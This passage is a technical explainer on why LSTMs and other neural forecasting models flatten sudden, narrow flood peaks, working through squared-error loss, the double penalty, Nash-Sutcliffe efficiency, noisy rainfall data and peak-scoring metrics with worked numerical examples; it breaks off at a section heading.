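# Why neural sequence models underpredict sudden, narrow peaks, and how this has been tested on floods

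## Narrow peaks, the models that predict them and the terms used to judge them

Neural sequence models are networks that process measurements in time order to predict the values of a series, such as the flow of a river, the wind at a weather station or a region's demand for electricity. They often predict sudden, short-lived peaks too low, too late or not at all. Most research on underprediction (a predicted peak lower than the observed one) comes from hydrology, where the peaks are floods. Hydrologists predict discharge, the volume of water passing a river section per unit of time, and call a plot of discharge against time a hydrograph.

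Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026), in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits…*, show a hydrograph for a flash flood in a small headwater basin. Observed discharge rises suddenly to a tall, narrow peak and falls back within hours. The plot also shows discharge simulated by a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the most common kind of neural network in river modelling. The simulated discharge rises too slowly and peaks far below the observed maximum. The network's inputs included hourly rainfall for the storm, so missing rainfall data do not explain the gap, though errors in those data might.

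Several explanations fit a plot like that one. Floods in small basins tend to be narrow, abrupt, rare and extreme all at once, and each of these properties causes a different problem.

### Narrow, abrupt, rare and extreme

A peak is narrow when it rises and falls within a few time steps, a span shorter than the uncertainty about its timing. Flash floods are the usual case. In *Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Modeling for Hourly Streamflow Prediction and Assimilation*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe them as rapid rises that appear and subside within hours, with rise times under six hours. Suppose a peak lasts three hours and a model predicts the right height but four hours late. The model is penalized twice, once for missing the flood and once for predicting one that never happened. Under squared error, predicting a low, wide bump can give a lower error, as the next section shows.

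Abruptness refers only to the speed of the rise. On 4 July 2025 the Guadalupe River in Texas rose by more than 8 metres in 45 minutes, according to PreventionWeb's *Flash Flood in Texas*. NASA's *Tracking Weather Extremes* reports that the rain that caused it reached 170 mm in three hours at the town of Hunt. Shortly before such a rise, the river's level gives almost no sign of it, so a model that relies heavily on recent discharge has little information to predict it from, and the warning has to come from the rain. An abrupt rise need not lead to a narrow peak, since a river below a dam can rise sharply within an hour and then stay high for a week.

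Rare peaks make up very little of the training data. Ten years of hourly data from one gauge contain about 87,600 values. A flood that occurs once in those ten years and stays near its peak for three hours supplies three of them, so a network has only those three values from which to learn about the top of such a flood at that gauge.

Hydrologists express rarity as a return period, the average number of years between floods of at least a given size. A flood at least as large as the 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring each year, so the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Few gauge records are long enough to count such floods directly. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) instead fit a statistical distribution (the Pearson type III) to the logarithms of each river's annual peaks, using records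 of 26 to 116 years. At the gauges with the shorter records, the size of a 100-year flood is therefore an extrapolation. The method also assumes that the odds of a flood stay constant over time, even if the climate or land use changes.

For a neural network, a flow is extreme if it is large relative to the training data. The network must extrapolate to predict a peak above anything in those data, and the usual LSTM also has a fixed ceiling on its output, derived in a later section. To compare flows between catchments (a catchment, or basin, is the area of land that drains to one point on a river), hydrologists divide discharge by catchment area. This gives specific discharge in millimetres per day, the unit also used for rainfall. For example, a flow of 10 cubic metres per second from a catchment of 86.4 square kilometres is 10 mm per day. In these units, a 100-year flood in a dry catchment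 may be an ordinary flow in a wet one. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, use this to argue for training on many catchments together, since a new flood is then less likely to fall outside the range of the training data.

A rare flow is not necessarily extreme, since a modest burst of water in August is rare on a river that otherwise floods only in the spring thaw, yet well within the range of recorded flows. An extreme flood can also be slow, and a record flood on a large lowland river may take weeks to pass.

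### Simulations, forecasts and daily means

A simulation uses the observed weather up to the moment it predicts. A forecast predicts ahead without the observed weather for the time in between, and its lead time is how far ahead it predicts. Dolich, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAMELS-DE-1h* that most hydrological studies test their models as simulations. Flood services, however, typically need forecasts 24 to 72 hours ahead.

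Forecasters can fill the gap with a weather model's output, but that model's errors then carry over into the predicted discharge. *Everything everywhere all at once* (Acuña Espinoza, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, 2026) does this with archived forecasts from the German Weather Service's ICON-D2 model. Other studies leave the gap empty. *The Merit of River Network Topology for Neural Flood Forecasting* (Kirschstein and Sun, 2024) gives the network the past 24 hours of discharge and weather at every gauge (a station that measures river level or discharge) and has it predict the discharge six hours later. If a storm breaks two hours into those six, the inputs include none of its rain, so the network cannot compute the flood from rainfall, though air pressure or wet soil may still give it a hint.

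An underpredicted peak therefore means different things in a simulation and a forecast. A simulation's inputs include the rain that caused the flood, so a missed peak points to a problem with the model or the rainfall data. A forecast may miss the peak because predicting it required information nobody could have had at the time.

A long time step can also hide a peak. If the river in the earlier catchment of 86.4 square kilometres runs at 2 cubic metres per second for 21 hours of a day and at 50 for the other three, the mean for the day is 8. A model of daily means that returns exactly 8 has made no error, but its output does not show the peak of 50. Dolich and colleagues give a real example, a 100-year flood on the river Ölschnitz in Bavaria, in a catchment of 63.8 square kilometres, where the daily means smooth away both the peak and the smaller rises on either side.

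Despite this, daily means are the standard target, partly because hourly data takes more computation. LSTMs for rivers usually read about a year of weather before each prediction, because snow and groundwater from months ago still affect today's flow. A year is 365 steps in daily data but 8,760 in hourly data. *Rainfall-Runoff Prediction at Multiple Timescales with a Single Long Short-Term Memory Network* (Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of steps by processing the distant past in coarse steps and only the recent past in fine ones. This is the network in the opening hydrograph. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues likewise reduce 8,736 hours to 360 daily steps followed by 96 hourly ones.

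The other reason is the supply of data. Much of the research uses the CAMELS datasets (Catchment Attributes and Meteorology for Large-sample Studies), most of which are daily. CAMELS-US covers 671 catchments in the contiguous United States, which range from 4 to 25,000 square kilometres and have largely natural flow. Many studies use a subset of about 500. CAMELS-CH is its Swiss counterpart. LamaH-CE has hourly records from 859 gauges across 170,000 square kilometres of central Europe, mostly in the Danube's river network. It is suitable for graph networks because it also lists which gauges lie downstream of others.

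Frame and colleagues ran all their experiments on daily data. Dolich, Acuña Espinoza and Loritz wrote in *Towards Accurate Flood Predictions in Small, Fast-Responding Catchments Using Hourly CAMELS-DE Data* (2025) that tests of LSTMs had mostly used daily steps and catchments above 250 square kilometres. Such tests can show how a network handles a rare or an extreme amount of water in a day, but they provide little direct evidence of how it handles a three-hour spike.

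### One time step of an LSTM

An LSTM carries a memory from one time step to the next. The memory is a list of numbers, the cell state $c$, with one entry for each memory cell; Frame and colleagues use 128 cells, Kratzert and colleagues 256. Beside it runs a second list of the same length, the hidden state $h$, which holds the part of the memory that the network passes on. At each step $t$ the network receives the inputs $x_t$, which are the weather of that day or hour together with fixed facts about the catchment such as its soils and slopes. It then computes six quantities:

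$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The matrices $W$ and $V$ and the offsets $b$ are the parameters that training adjusts. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

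The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old memory value is kept at each step. At 0.99 per day, a cell loses its content over months, much as a snowpack or an aquifer does, while at 0.3 it is nearly empty after a few days. The input gate $i_t$ sets what share of the new content, the candidate $g_t$, enters the memory, and the fifth equation adds that share to the old content that was kept. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state at this step, so a cell can hold a value for weeks without affecting the prediction.

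If a cell's state is 1.0 when a storm arrives, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.8 and a candidate value of 0.5 give a new state of 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.3. The hyperbolic tangent of 1.3 is about 0.86, so with an output gate of 0.5 the hidden state is about 0.43.

A last layer turns the hidden state into discharge. In the common design it is linear, a weighted sum of the entries of $h_t$ plus a constant:

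$$\hat{y}_t = b + \sum_k w_k h_{k,t}$$

If the weight of the example cell is 10 mm per day, the cell contributes 4.3 mm per day to the prediction.

Kratzert and colleagues link the popularity of LSTMs among hydrologists to this structure, since a catchment also has a state (snow, soil moisture, groundwater) that the weather updates and that determines the flow. However, the entries of $c$ have no physical units, and the six equations do not require the water that leaves to match the water that came in. The equations do allow an abrupt rise. All the gates respond to the current input, so heavy rain can push the input and output gates from near 0 to near 1 within one step, and the hidden state can jump with them, but training may never produce parameters that behave this way.

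### One layer of a graph network

An LSTM of this kind treats each gauge separately, even when two gauges lie on the same river. A graph neural network passes information between gauges. Each gauge is a node, and each stretch of river between neighbouring gauges is an edge. A matrix $A$ records the edges. Its entry for a pair of gauges is 1 (or some other weight) if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise.

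In Kirschstein and Sun's network a first layer condenses the past 24 hours at each gauge into a list of 128 numbers. Stack these lists as the rows of a table $H$. In its plainest form, a graph layer then computes

$$H_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\bar{A} H \Theta)$$

Multiplying by $\bar{A}$ replaces each gauge's list with a weighted mix of its own list and those of its neighbours. Multiplying by $\Theta$, a matrix of trained parameters that all gauges share, recombines the numbers within each list. ReLU then sets negative results to zero.

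The bar over $A$ marks two adjustments. Each gauge gets an edge to itself, since otherwise the layer would leave out that gauge's own data. The layer also divides each weight by the square root of the product of the two gauges' total edge weights, which keeps gauges with many neighbours from dominating. For three gauges in a row, with two-way edges of weight 1, the totals are 2, 3 and 2, including the self-edges. The middle gauge then takes a third of its own values and 1/√6, about 0.41, of each neighbour's.

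Each layer carries information across one edge. Kirschstein and Sun stack 19 layers because the longest path in their river network has 19 edges, and they use layer types that also carry part of their input forward unmixed. If every edge is removed except those from each gauge to itself, the network handles each gauge separately. Researchers can therefore test whether the map of the river helps by comparing results with and without the edges between gauges.

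### Conceptual, process-based and hybrid models

Neural networks are an alternative to older kinds of model, such as conceptual models, which represent a catchment as a few linked water stores. HBV, a Swedish model that recurs in this literature, has five: snow, meltwater held in the snow, soil moisture, and an upper and a lower store beneath the soil. Simple rules determine how water moves between them, and hydrologists calibrate the parameters of those rules, such as how much water the soil can hold, until the computed discharge fits the record. The Sacramento model, which Frame and colleagues use as a benchmark, is also a conceptual model.

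Process-based models start from equations for how water moves over land, through soil and down channels, and usually solve them on a fine grid. The US National Water Model does this for the contiguous United States. LARSIM, which flood services in Germany, France and several neighbouring countries run, divides the state of Baden-Württemberg and its surroundings into about 45,000 cells of one square kilometre. The distinction between process-based and conceptual models is not sharp, since process-based models also contain simplified stores and parameters that need calibration.

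In a hybrid model, a neural network sets the parameters of a conceptual model, which then computes the discharge. Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues use HBV as the conceptual model. Their network takes in the weather and the features of each small sub-basin and returns HBV's parameters, each within a range that the developers chose in advance. HBV turns rain into runoff, and a routing scheme moves the runoff down the river. Every part is differentiable, so training can trace an error in discharge back through the water equations to the network's own parameters. Because the network never outputs discharge directly, a flood of any size has to come from HBV's water stores, which track the rain that went in.

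### The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency

To score a model over a whole record, hydrologists most often use the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE). It compares the model's squared errors with those of a very crude rival, one that predicts the observed mean $\bar{y}$ at every step:

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_t$ is the observed discharge and $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted discharge. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does no better than always predicting the mean scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0, with no lower limit.

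Suppose a river's discharge on five days is 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, with a mean of 2. Always predicting 2 gives squared errors of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16, totalling 20. A model that predicts 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4 is wrong only on the last day, with a squared error of 4, so its NSE is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. Studies of many rivers compute one score for each gauge and usually report the median.

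## Why squared error and averaging flatten a peak of uncertain timing

Training adjusts a network's parameters to minimize the loss, a measure of its error on the training data. Most forecasters use the mean squared error or a scaled version of it, such as the NSE. When one input can lead to several outcomes, the loss determines which single number is the best prediction. For a narrow peak of uncertain timing, that number can lie far below the peak.

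### The mean and the median as best predictions

Imagine all the occasions on which a network receives the same input $x$. The discharge $y$ that follows differs between them, because the input leaves out part of what drives the river. The average of these outcomes is the conditional mean, $m = E[y \mid x]$. For any prediction $a$, the error splits into two parts:

$$y - a = (y - m) + (m - a)$$

Now square both sides and average over the outcomes. The cross term contains the average of $y - m$, which is zero, so

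$$E[(y-a)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) + (m-a)^2$$

The first term is the variance of the outcomes, which no prediction can change. The second is zero only at $a = m$, so the conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error.

The median minimizes the expected absolute error. Raising a prediction by a tiny amount δ adds δ to the error for every outcome below it and subtracts δ for every outcome above it. Raising the prediction therefore reduces the expected error while more than half of the probability lies above it, and lowering it does so while more than half lies below.

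The mean and the median of a spiky series can be far apart. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile daily price that is usually small and occasionally very large. One forecaster knew the process and predicted the true conditional mean each day, while another predicted 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the informed forecaster had a much lower mean squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the constant forecast did slightly better on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The median here is 0.455 times the mean. River flow is skewed in the same direction, with many low values and a few very high ones, so switching to absolute error can lower predicted peaks further.

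Even the best prediction under squared error varies less than the river does. Applying the same split to all inputs together gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid x]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)]$$

The first term on the right is the variance of the best prediction, and the second is the variance that the inputs leave unexplained. Unless the second term is zero, the best prediction varies less than the discharge. If the inputs explain 75% of the variance, the standard deviation of the best prediction is √0.75, or about 87%, of the observed one. The average level is still correct, because the conditional means average to the overall mean. The prediction can therefore have the right total volume of water over the years while its floods are too low.

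A larger network does not solve this, since it only brings the prediction closer to the conditional mean. *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (2026) describes an extreme case. Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on squared error estimate the conditional mean, which contains no useful information when a financial series has no predictable structure.

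### A one-hour peak in any of five hours

In a simple example, a river stands at 0 except for one hour, when it peaks at 100. The inputs show that the peak will come in one of the next five hours, each equally likely. The table compares three predictions by their expected error, summed over the five hours.

| Prediction | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 in every hour | 8,000 | 160 |
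| 0 in every hour | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 in one guessed hour, 0 in the others | 16,000 | 160 |

The flat prediction of 20 is 80 too low in the peak hour and 20 too high in the other four, so its total squared error is 6,400 + 4 × 400 = 8,000. Predicting zero in every hour gives an error of 100², or 10,000. A guess that puts the full peak of 100 in one hour is exactly right one time in five. Otherwise it is wrong by 100 in two hours, for an error of 20,000, so its expected squared error is 0.8 × 20,000 = 16,000.

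In each hour the mean is 20 and the median is 0, so minimising squared error gives the low, wide bump and minimising absolute error gives no peak at all. The bump contains the right amount of water, since five hours at 20 equal one hour at 100, but no possible flood has that shape. *Dirichlet-Guided Group Forecasting for Alleviating Over-smoothing in Time Series Forecasting* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. When averages of possible futures are not always possible futures themselves, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error can be a future that never occurs. The paper also shows that giving a network several outputs does not fix this if training compares every output with the same observed future, because the best value for each output is then the same conditional mean.

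Under squared error, better information about the timing raises the predicted bump only in proportion to the probability of the peak in that hour. If one hour has a 60% chance of the peak and the other four have 10% each, the best prediction is 60 in the favoured hour and 10 in each of the others, with an expected squared error of 6,000. Predicting the full 100 in the favoured hour and zero elsewhere gives 8,000. Under absolute error, the best prediction includes a one-hour peak at full height if one hour has more than an even chance of it, and omits the peak otherwise. Here the favoured hour's median rises from 0 to 100, and predicting the full peak there has an expected absolute error of 80, compared with 100 for predicting zero throughout.

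The width of the peak matters as much as the uncertainty about its timing. Take a rectangular peak of height $H$ that lasts $w$ hours and is equally likely to start in any of $k$ consecutive hours. It covers a given hour only if it started in that hour or in one of the $w - 1$ hours before. At most min(w, k) of the $k$ possible starts satisfy this, so the highest value of the conditional mean is

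$$H \cdot \frac{\min(w,k)}{k}$$

With five possible starting hours, a one-hour peak of 100 shrinks to 20 and a three-hour peak to 60. A peak of five hours or more keeps its full height, and the uncertainty only makes its sides slope. An uncertainty of a few hours can therefore greatly lower the predicted peak of a flash flood but barely affect the predicted crest of a week-long flood.

### The double penalty

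The guessed peak in the table scores worst because a mistimed peak counts as two errors, which meteorologists call the double penalty. They first encountered it as a problem when comparing finished forecasts. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) shows that it has a larger effect in training, because a network can lower its error by making storms weaker.

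Electricity forecasters have the same problem with household demand. Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts*, compared four forecasts of a single peak within 20 time steps. A well-timed peak had an error of 0.20, a flat forecast at the average level had 0.82, and a correctly shaped peak a few steps away from the real one had 0.99. Yet someone planning to reduce the peak with a battery could have made some use of the mistimed forecast and none of the flat one. According to the *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021), errors at peaks usually cost much more than other errors, so a score that ranks the flat forecast above the mistimed one is a poor guide to their value.

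*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a formula for the penalty in weather maps. If a forecast contains a wave of the right amplitude $A$ but shifts it by an angle φ of its cycle, the mean squared error is

$$A^2(1 - \cos\varphi)$$

For small shifts, this error grows with the square of φ, and a given distance is a larger angle on a shorter wave. Under this approximation, a 50 km shift produces 1,600 times as much squared error for a storm system with a wavelength of about 200 km as for a planetary wave of about 8,000 km. (The exact cosine gives about 1,300, because 50 km is not a small shift for the storm.) Omitting the wave gives an error of $A^2/2$, so predicting it at full strength is worse than omitting it once the shift exceeds a sixth of a wavelength. The storm in this example is shifted by a quarter of a wavelength, so predicting it gives twice the error of omitting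 it.

### Why the best NSE goes to a model that varies too little

The NSE has the same preference built in. Let $r$ be the correlation between predicted and observed discharge, α the ratio of the predicted to the observed standard deviation, and β the difference between their means divided by the observed standard deviation. Expanding the squared error gives

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \sigma_{\hat{y}}^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2r\,\sigma_{\hat{y}}\sigma_y + (\mu_{\hat{y}} - \mu_y)^2$$

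Dividing by the observed variance and subtracting the result from 1 turns this into

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 2\alpha r - \alpha^2 - \beta^2 = r^2 - (\alpha - r)^2 - \beta^2$$

Gupta, Kling and colleagues derived the first of these two forms in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (2009). The second rearranges the first to show that, for a given correlation, the NSE is highest at α = $r$, and $r$ is below 1 for every imperfect model. If $r$ is 0.8 and the mean is right, a model with the correct amount of variation scores 0.60, while one that varies 20% too little scores 0.64.

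Gupta and colleagues calibrated a conceptual model similar to HBV on daily data from 49 Austrian catchments, once for the highest NSE and once for the highest Kling-Gupta efficiency, their own measure of how far $r$, α and the ratio of the means lie from 1. The correlations hardly differed, but α came within 10% of its ideal value in only 18% of the catchments with the NSE and in all of them with the new score. On the river Pitten, switching to the new score improved the correlation slightly, raised α from 0.90 to 1.00 and reduced the error in the mean, yet the NSE fell from 0.742 to 0.730. The model contained no neural network, so the flattening cannot be peculiar to LSTMs.

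Subich and colleagues found the same relation in weather forecasting. They show that when the weather is only partly predictable, squared error is lowest if the forecast's spread shrinks in proportion to its correlation with reality. They then tracked temperature patterns about 400 km across during the training of GraphCast, a neural network for global weather. After a short initial phase, the strength of the predicted patterns closely followed their correlation with the real ones. The same network produced sharp forecasts when they changed the loss, which suggests that the loss was the main cause of the weakened patterns.

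River LSTMs fit the relation less exactly. In *Rainfall-Runoff Prediction at Multiple Timescales with a Single Long Short-Term Memory Network*, the most accurate version of the hourly LSTM has a median $r$ of 0.885 and a median α of 0.828 across 516 catchments in the United States. If the loss alone set the spread, α should be near 0.885. The comparison is rough, since the two medians may come from different catchments and the test years lie outside the training period, but it suggests that the predictions of these LSTMs are even flatter than squared error requires. The difference lowers the NSE by only $(\alpha - r)^2$, or about 0.003.

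*Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) proves that when the NSE itself is the loss for many series, the best prediction is a weighted mean in which each possible record counts in inverse proportion to its own variance. Records with a large flood therefore count less. For example, if a five-hour record is zero except for a peak in the third hour, and that peak is equally likely to be 50 or 100, the ordinary mean for that hour is 75. Under this loss, the record with the smaller peak gets four times the weight, so the best prediction is 60.

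In principle, the multi-timescale LSTM avoids this extra reduction. Its loss divides each catchment's squared errors by that catchment's variance over the whole training period, which is a fixed number. As long as the network can distinguish between catchments, its best prediction for each is still the ordinary conditional mean.

### Does squared error suppress peaks because it punishes large errors?

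A common, simpler explanation of low peaks is that squared error penalizes large errors heavily, so a network learns to avoid high predictions. Gasparin, Lukovic and Alippi (2019) give an early version in *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*. They trained several kinds of network to predict the next day's electricity use in a single house near Paris, in 96 steps of 15 minutes, from past use alone. Their best network followed the general trend but missed the steep peaks. They suggested that squared error could discourage high predictions "as large errors are hugely penalized". Alternatively, they suggested, some of the peaks could be unpredictable noise from the residents' behaviour.

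The first explanation is incomplete, because a missed peak is also a large error. Predicting 0 when the true value is 100 gives the same squared error as predicting 100 when the true value is 0. If the inputs determine the peak, predicting its full height minimizes squared error, and the heavy penalty for a large miss pushes the prediction up.

The five-hour example shows that heavier penalties can even raise a flattened peak. Replace the square with a power $p$ greater than 1, so that the loss is $|\text{error}|^p$. In each hour the best prediction $c$ minimises $\tfrac{1}{5}(100-c)^p + \tfrac{4}{5}c^p$, which gives

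$$c = \frac{100}{1 + 4^{1/(p-1)}}$$

For $p$ = 2, the best prediction is again 20. It rises to 33 for $p$ = 3 and 39 for $p$ = 4, and approaches 50 as $p$ grows without limit. As $p$ falls towards 1, which is absolute error, the best prediction falls to 0. A higher power therefore raises the prediction of a rare peak, though not to its full height, so the suppression doesn't come from penalizing large errors heavily. Haben and colleagues used a fourth power in the comparison above to make missed peaks count heavily, and the flat forecast still beat the mistimed one.

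Squared error therefore flattens a peak only when the outcome is uncertain, the data are noisy, or the network cannot represent or has not learned the response. The two explanations by Gasparin and colleagues are thus parts of a single one, since squared error flattens peaks when behaviour is unpredictable. Their best network explained only about 28% of the variance in the household's use. By the relation α = r, an ideal prediction with that little information would vary roughly half as much as the real demand (√0.28 is about 0.53). The previous days' data don't show when someone will switch on a kettle or an oven at an irregular hour, so even a perfect network should be expected to predict low peaks here.

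### Averages over time, space and ensembles

Squared-error loss trains the model to predict the conditional mean, which is an average over possible futures. Averaging also happens before and after training, and those averages have different remedies.

Averaging flow over a day removes short peaks from the training target. Training on hourly data restores them, but the multi-timescale LSTM gains little from this. In the median catchment, it underpredicts the volume of the highest 2% of flows by 17.7% in its daily predictions and by 16.3% in its hourly predictions. One likely reason is that the median timing error of its hourly peaks is about 3.5 hours. A three-hour flood predicted 3.5 hours early or late does not overlap the observed flood at all. The loss also contains a term that keeps the mean of each day's 24 hourly predictions close to the daily prediction. This term constrains the day's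 volume but not its shape, because a flat day can satisfy it as well as a sharp peak can.

The multi-timescale LSTM receives one rainfall value per hour for each catchment, averaged over its whole area. A mean of 6 mm could be light rain everywhere, or a cloudburst that drops 60 mm on a tenth of the catchment and none on the rest. If the soil can absorb 20 mm at any point, the light rain produces no runoff, while the cloudburst produces 40 mm on a tenth of the area, or 4 mm averaged over the catchment. If one in four such cases is a cloudburst, the best prediction from the mean alone is 1 mm. A map of the rain would distinguish the two directly. The network's inputs do include the share of rain that comes from convective clouds, the kind that produce thunderstorms, which may help it tell them apart.

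Averaging over an ensemble happens after training. Networks that start from different random parameters make somewhat different predictions, and researchers often average them. The results for the multi-timescale LSTM come from the average of ten networks. For predictions $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_K$ with mean $\bar{\hat{y}}$, the squared errors satisfy

$$(\bar{\hat{y}} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2$$

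The mean prediction's squared error is therefore lower than the members' average squared error by exactly the spread between their predictions. Suppose five networks each predict the full one-hour peak from the earlier example, each in a different hour. Each network has an expected squared error of 16,000. Their mean is the flat prediction of 20, which has an expected squared error of 8,000, and the difference of 8,000 is the spread between the five predictions. Their median is zero in every hour. If all five agree on the hour, both the mean and the median keep the full peak.

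An ensemble's average can therefore misrepresent its members' predictions. Looking at each member separately shows whether it predicted a sharp peak, but it may not have. Subich and colleagues mention a weather ensemble of 29 separately trained networks whose overall spread is realistic, although each network still produces forecasts that are too smooth.

### Noisy inputs weaken the response

Errors in the rainfall data flatten peaks even when the timing is certain. Suppose that the true rainfall of storms has a standard deviation of 10 mm, and that every additional millimetre of rain adds 0.5 mm of runoff. The network sees a measurement whose random error has a standard deviation of 5 mm. If the true rainfall and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the slope that minimises squared error is

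$$0.5 \times \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 5^2} = 0.4$$

For a storm that measures 50 mm above average, the network should then predict 20 mm of additional runoff, instead of the 25 mm that the error-free relation would give. The lower slope is correct given the data, because an unusually high measurement is more likely than not to include a positive error. But the prediction is too low for a storm that truly brought 50 mm more than average. Random errors in the discharge record make the slope harder to estimate but do not lower it on average.

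Real rainfall errors are not this simple, and they often grow with the amount of rain. A separate experiment with the multi-timescale LSTM provides some indirect evidence that they matter. When two daily weather datasets were added to the network's hourly one, the hourly α in the median catchment rose from 0.874 to 0.905, and the shortfall in the highest 2% of flows shrank from 11.2% to 8.1%. This would be expected if the errors of different datasets partly cancel. The new datasets may also have contained rain that the first one missed, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. In either case, better weather data raised the predicted peaks without any change to the form of the loss.

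### Rare peaks and a preference for smooth functions

A network can underpredict even a peak that the inputs completely determine if it has not learned it yet, and one reason it may not have is that such peaks are rare. The ten years of hourly data from the previous section contain 87,600 values and a single three-hour flood. If a network misses each flood hour by 10 mm and every other hour by 0.1 mm, the flood makes up about 25% of the total squared error but only 0.3% of the total absolute error. Squared error therefore gives a rare peak far more weight in training than absolute error does, which is another reason to doubt that its heavy penalty on large misses is the problem.

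However, that weight is spread unevenly over training. Training usually uses small random batches of data and adjusts the parameters after each one. With 256 values per batch, fewer than one batch in a hundred contains any of the three flood hours. All the other batches adjust the model to fit ordinary flow. Many developers also limit the size of a single adjustment to keep training stable, which weakens the occasional large correction from a flood.

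Penalties on large parameters make rarity worse. Developers often add such a penalty to the loss so that the network does not fit every accident in the training data. Its effect is easy to calculate for a toy model with a single parameter $v$, which sets the height of the prediction in $n$ flood hours out of $N$ and has no influence on the others. The loss is

$$\frac{n}{N}(H - v)^2 + \lambda v^2$$

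where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at

$$v = H\,\frac{n}{n + \lambda N}$$

With $N$ = 87,600 and λ = 0.00001, the prediction reaches 77% of the true height for a flood with three hours in the record and 97% for one with 30 hours. These percentages do not carry over to a real network, which can produce a given height in many ways, but the penalty should still lower rare patterns more than common ones. It does so in this example even though nothing is uncertain.

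Neural networks also tend to learn smooth functions before sharp ones, which is called spectral bias. Subich and colleagues observed something similar in GraphCast, which learned to weaken fine detail faster than it learned to predict it. Patterns about 400 km across became too faint early in training, then recovered slowly and only partly. The network can weaken a pattern with little more than a smaller output, but to predict the pattern, it has to learn what causes it. This evidence comes from temperature maps, and floods may behave differently. If the same happens with river peaks, a network whose training stops early will predict lower peaks than its data would allow.

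The clearest evidence that a network can flatten predictable peaks comes from *Baguan-TS* (2026), which describes a forecasting model that looks up similar stretches of the past through attention, a mechanism that weights earlier time steps by their relevance. *Baguan-TS* trained two versions from scratch on a dataset with daily and weekly cycles and regularly recurring spikes. The ordinary version produced overly smooth forecasts and missed most of the spikes. The other version was also trained to find a copied segment of the past and return the values that belonged to it. It predicted the spikes accurately, and on artificial data it did better than the ordinary version at every level of sharpness. At the time of a spike, its attention went mostly to earlier spikes, to which the ordinary version gave unusually little weight.

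## How errors at peaks are measured, and how the measures can mislead

The NSE summarizes a whole record in one number, so it does not show how much of the error came from floods. Hydrologists therefore score the peaks separately as well. They usually choose the peaks from the observed record, and that choice alone can make even the best possible prediction look too low.

### From a hydrograph to a peak score

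Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, scored three models on daily data from 531 catchments in the United States. A program first found the local maxima in the observed discharge. It treated peaks as separate floods only if they were at least seven days apart, so that one flood with several crests did not count several times. It then dropped every peak below the catchment's one-year flood, which left 17,580 peaks, or about five per year. Finally, it took the simulated discharge that belonged to each observed peak and computed the absolute percentage error:

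$$\mathrm{APE} = 100 \times \frac{|y_{\text{obs}} - y_{\text{sim}}|}{y_{\text{obs}}}$$

The *metrics* documentation for NeuralHydrology, the software library used to train two of these models, specifies comparing the observed peak with the simulated value at the same time step. This matters most for narrow peaks. Suppose a river runs at 5 except during a three-hour flood of 100, and a model predicts the flood perfectly but four hours late. At the hour of the observed peak, the model still predicts 5, so the measured error in peak height is 95%, even though only the timing was wrong.

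The library's separate timing measure ignores peaks that stand out from the surrounding flow by less than one standard deviation of the record, then removes the lowest remaining peaks until all are at least 100 time steps apart, which is about four days in hourly data but more than three months in daily data. It then searches for a simulated peak within 12 hours of each remaining peak (three days for daily data) and averages the absolute time differences. Because the search is limited to this window, the measured error in hourly data can never exceed 12 hours, however late the simulated flood was.

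A third measure gives the fraction of observed peaks that have no simulated peak nearby. By default, it includes all peaks above the 80th percentile of flow, which rivers exceed on about 73 days a year. A simulated peak far below the observed flood can therefore count as a match. The library lists no measure of the opposite error, a simulated peak with no observed peak nearby.

Absolute errors also don't show whether a prediction was too high or too low, since predicting 50 or 150 for a peak of 100 gives the same 50% error. RTI International's *TEEHR Metrics* (2024) includes a signed version, which divides the sum of the differences between predicted and observed peaks by the sum of the observed peaks. The two errors in this example would cancel to zero, so the signed error is only informative alongside an absolute one.

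### High-flow bias ignores timing

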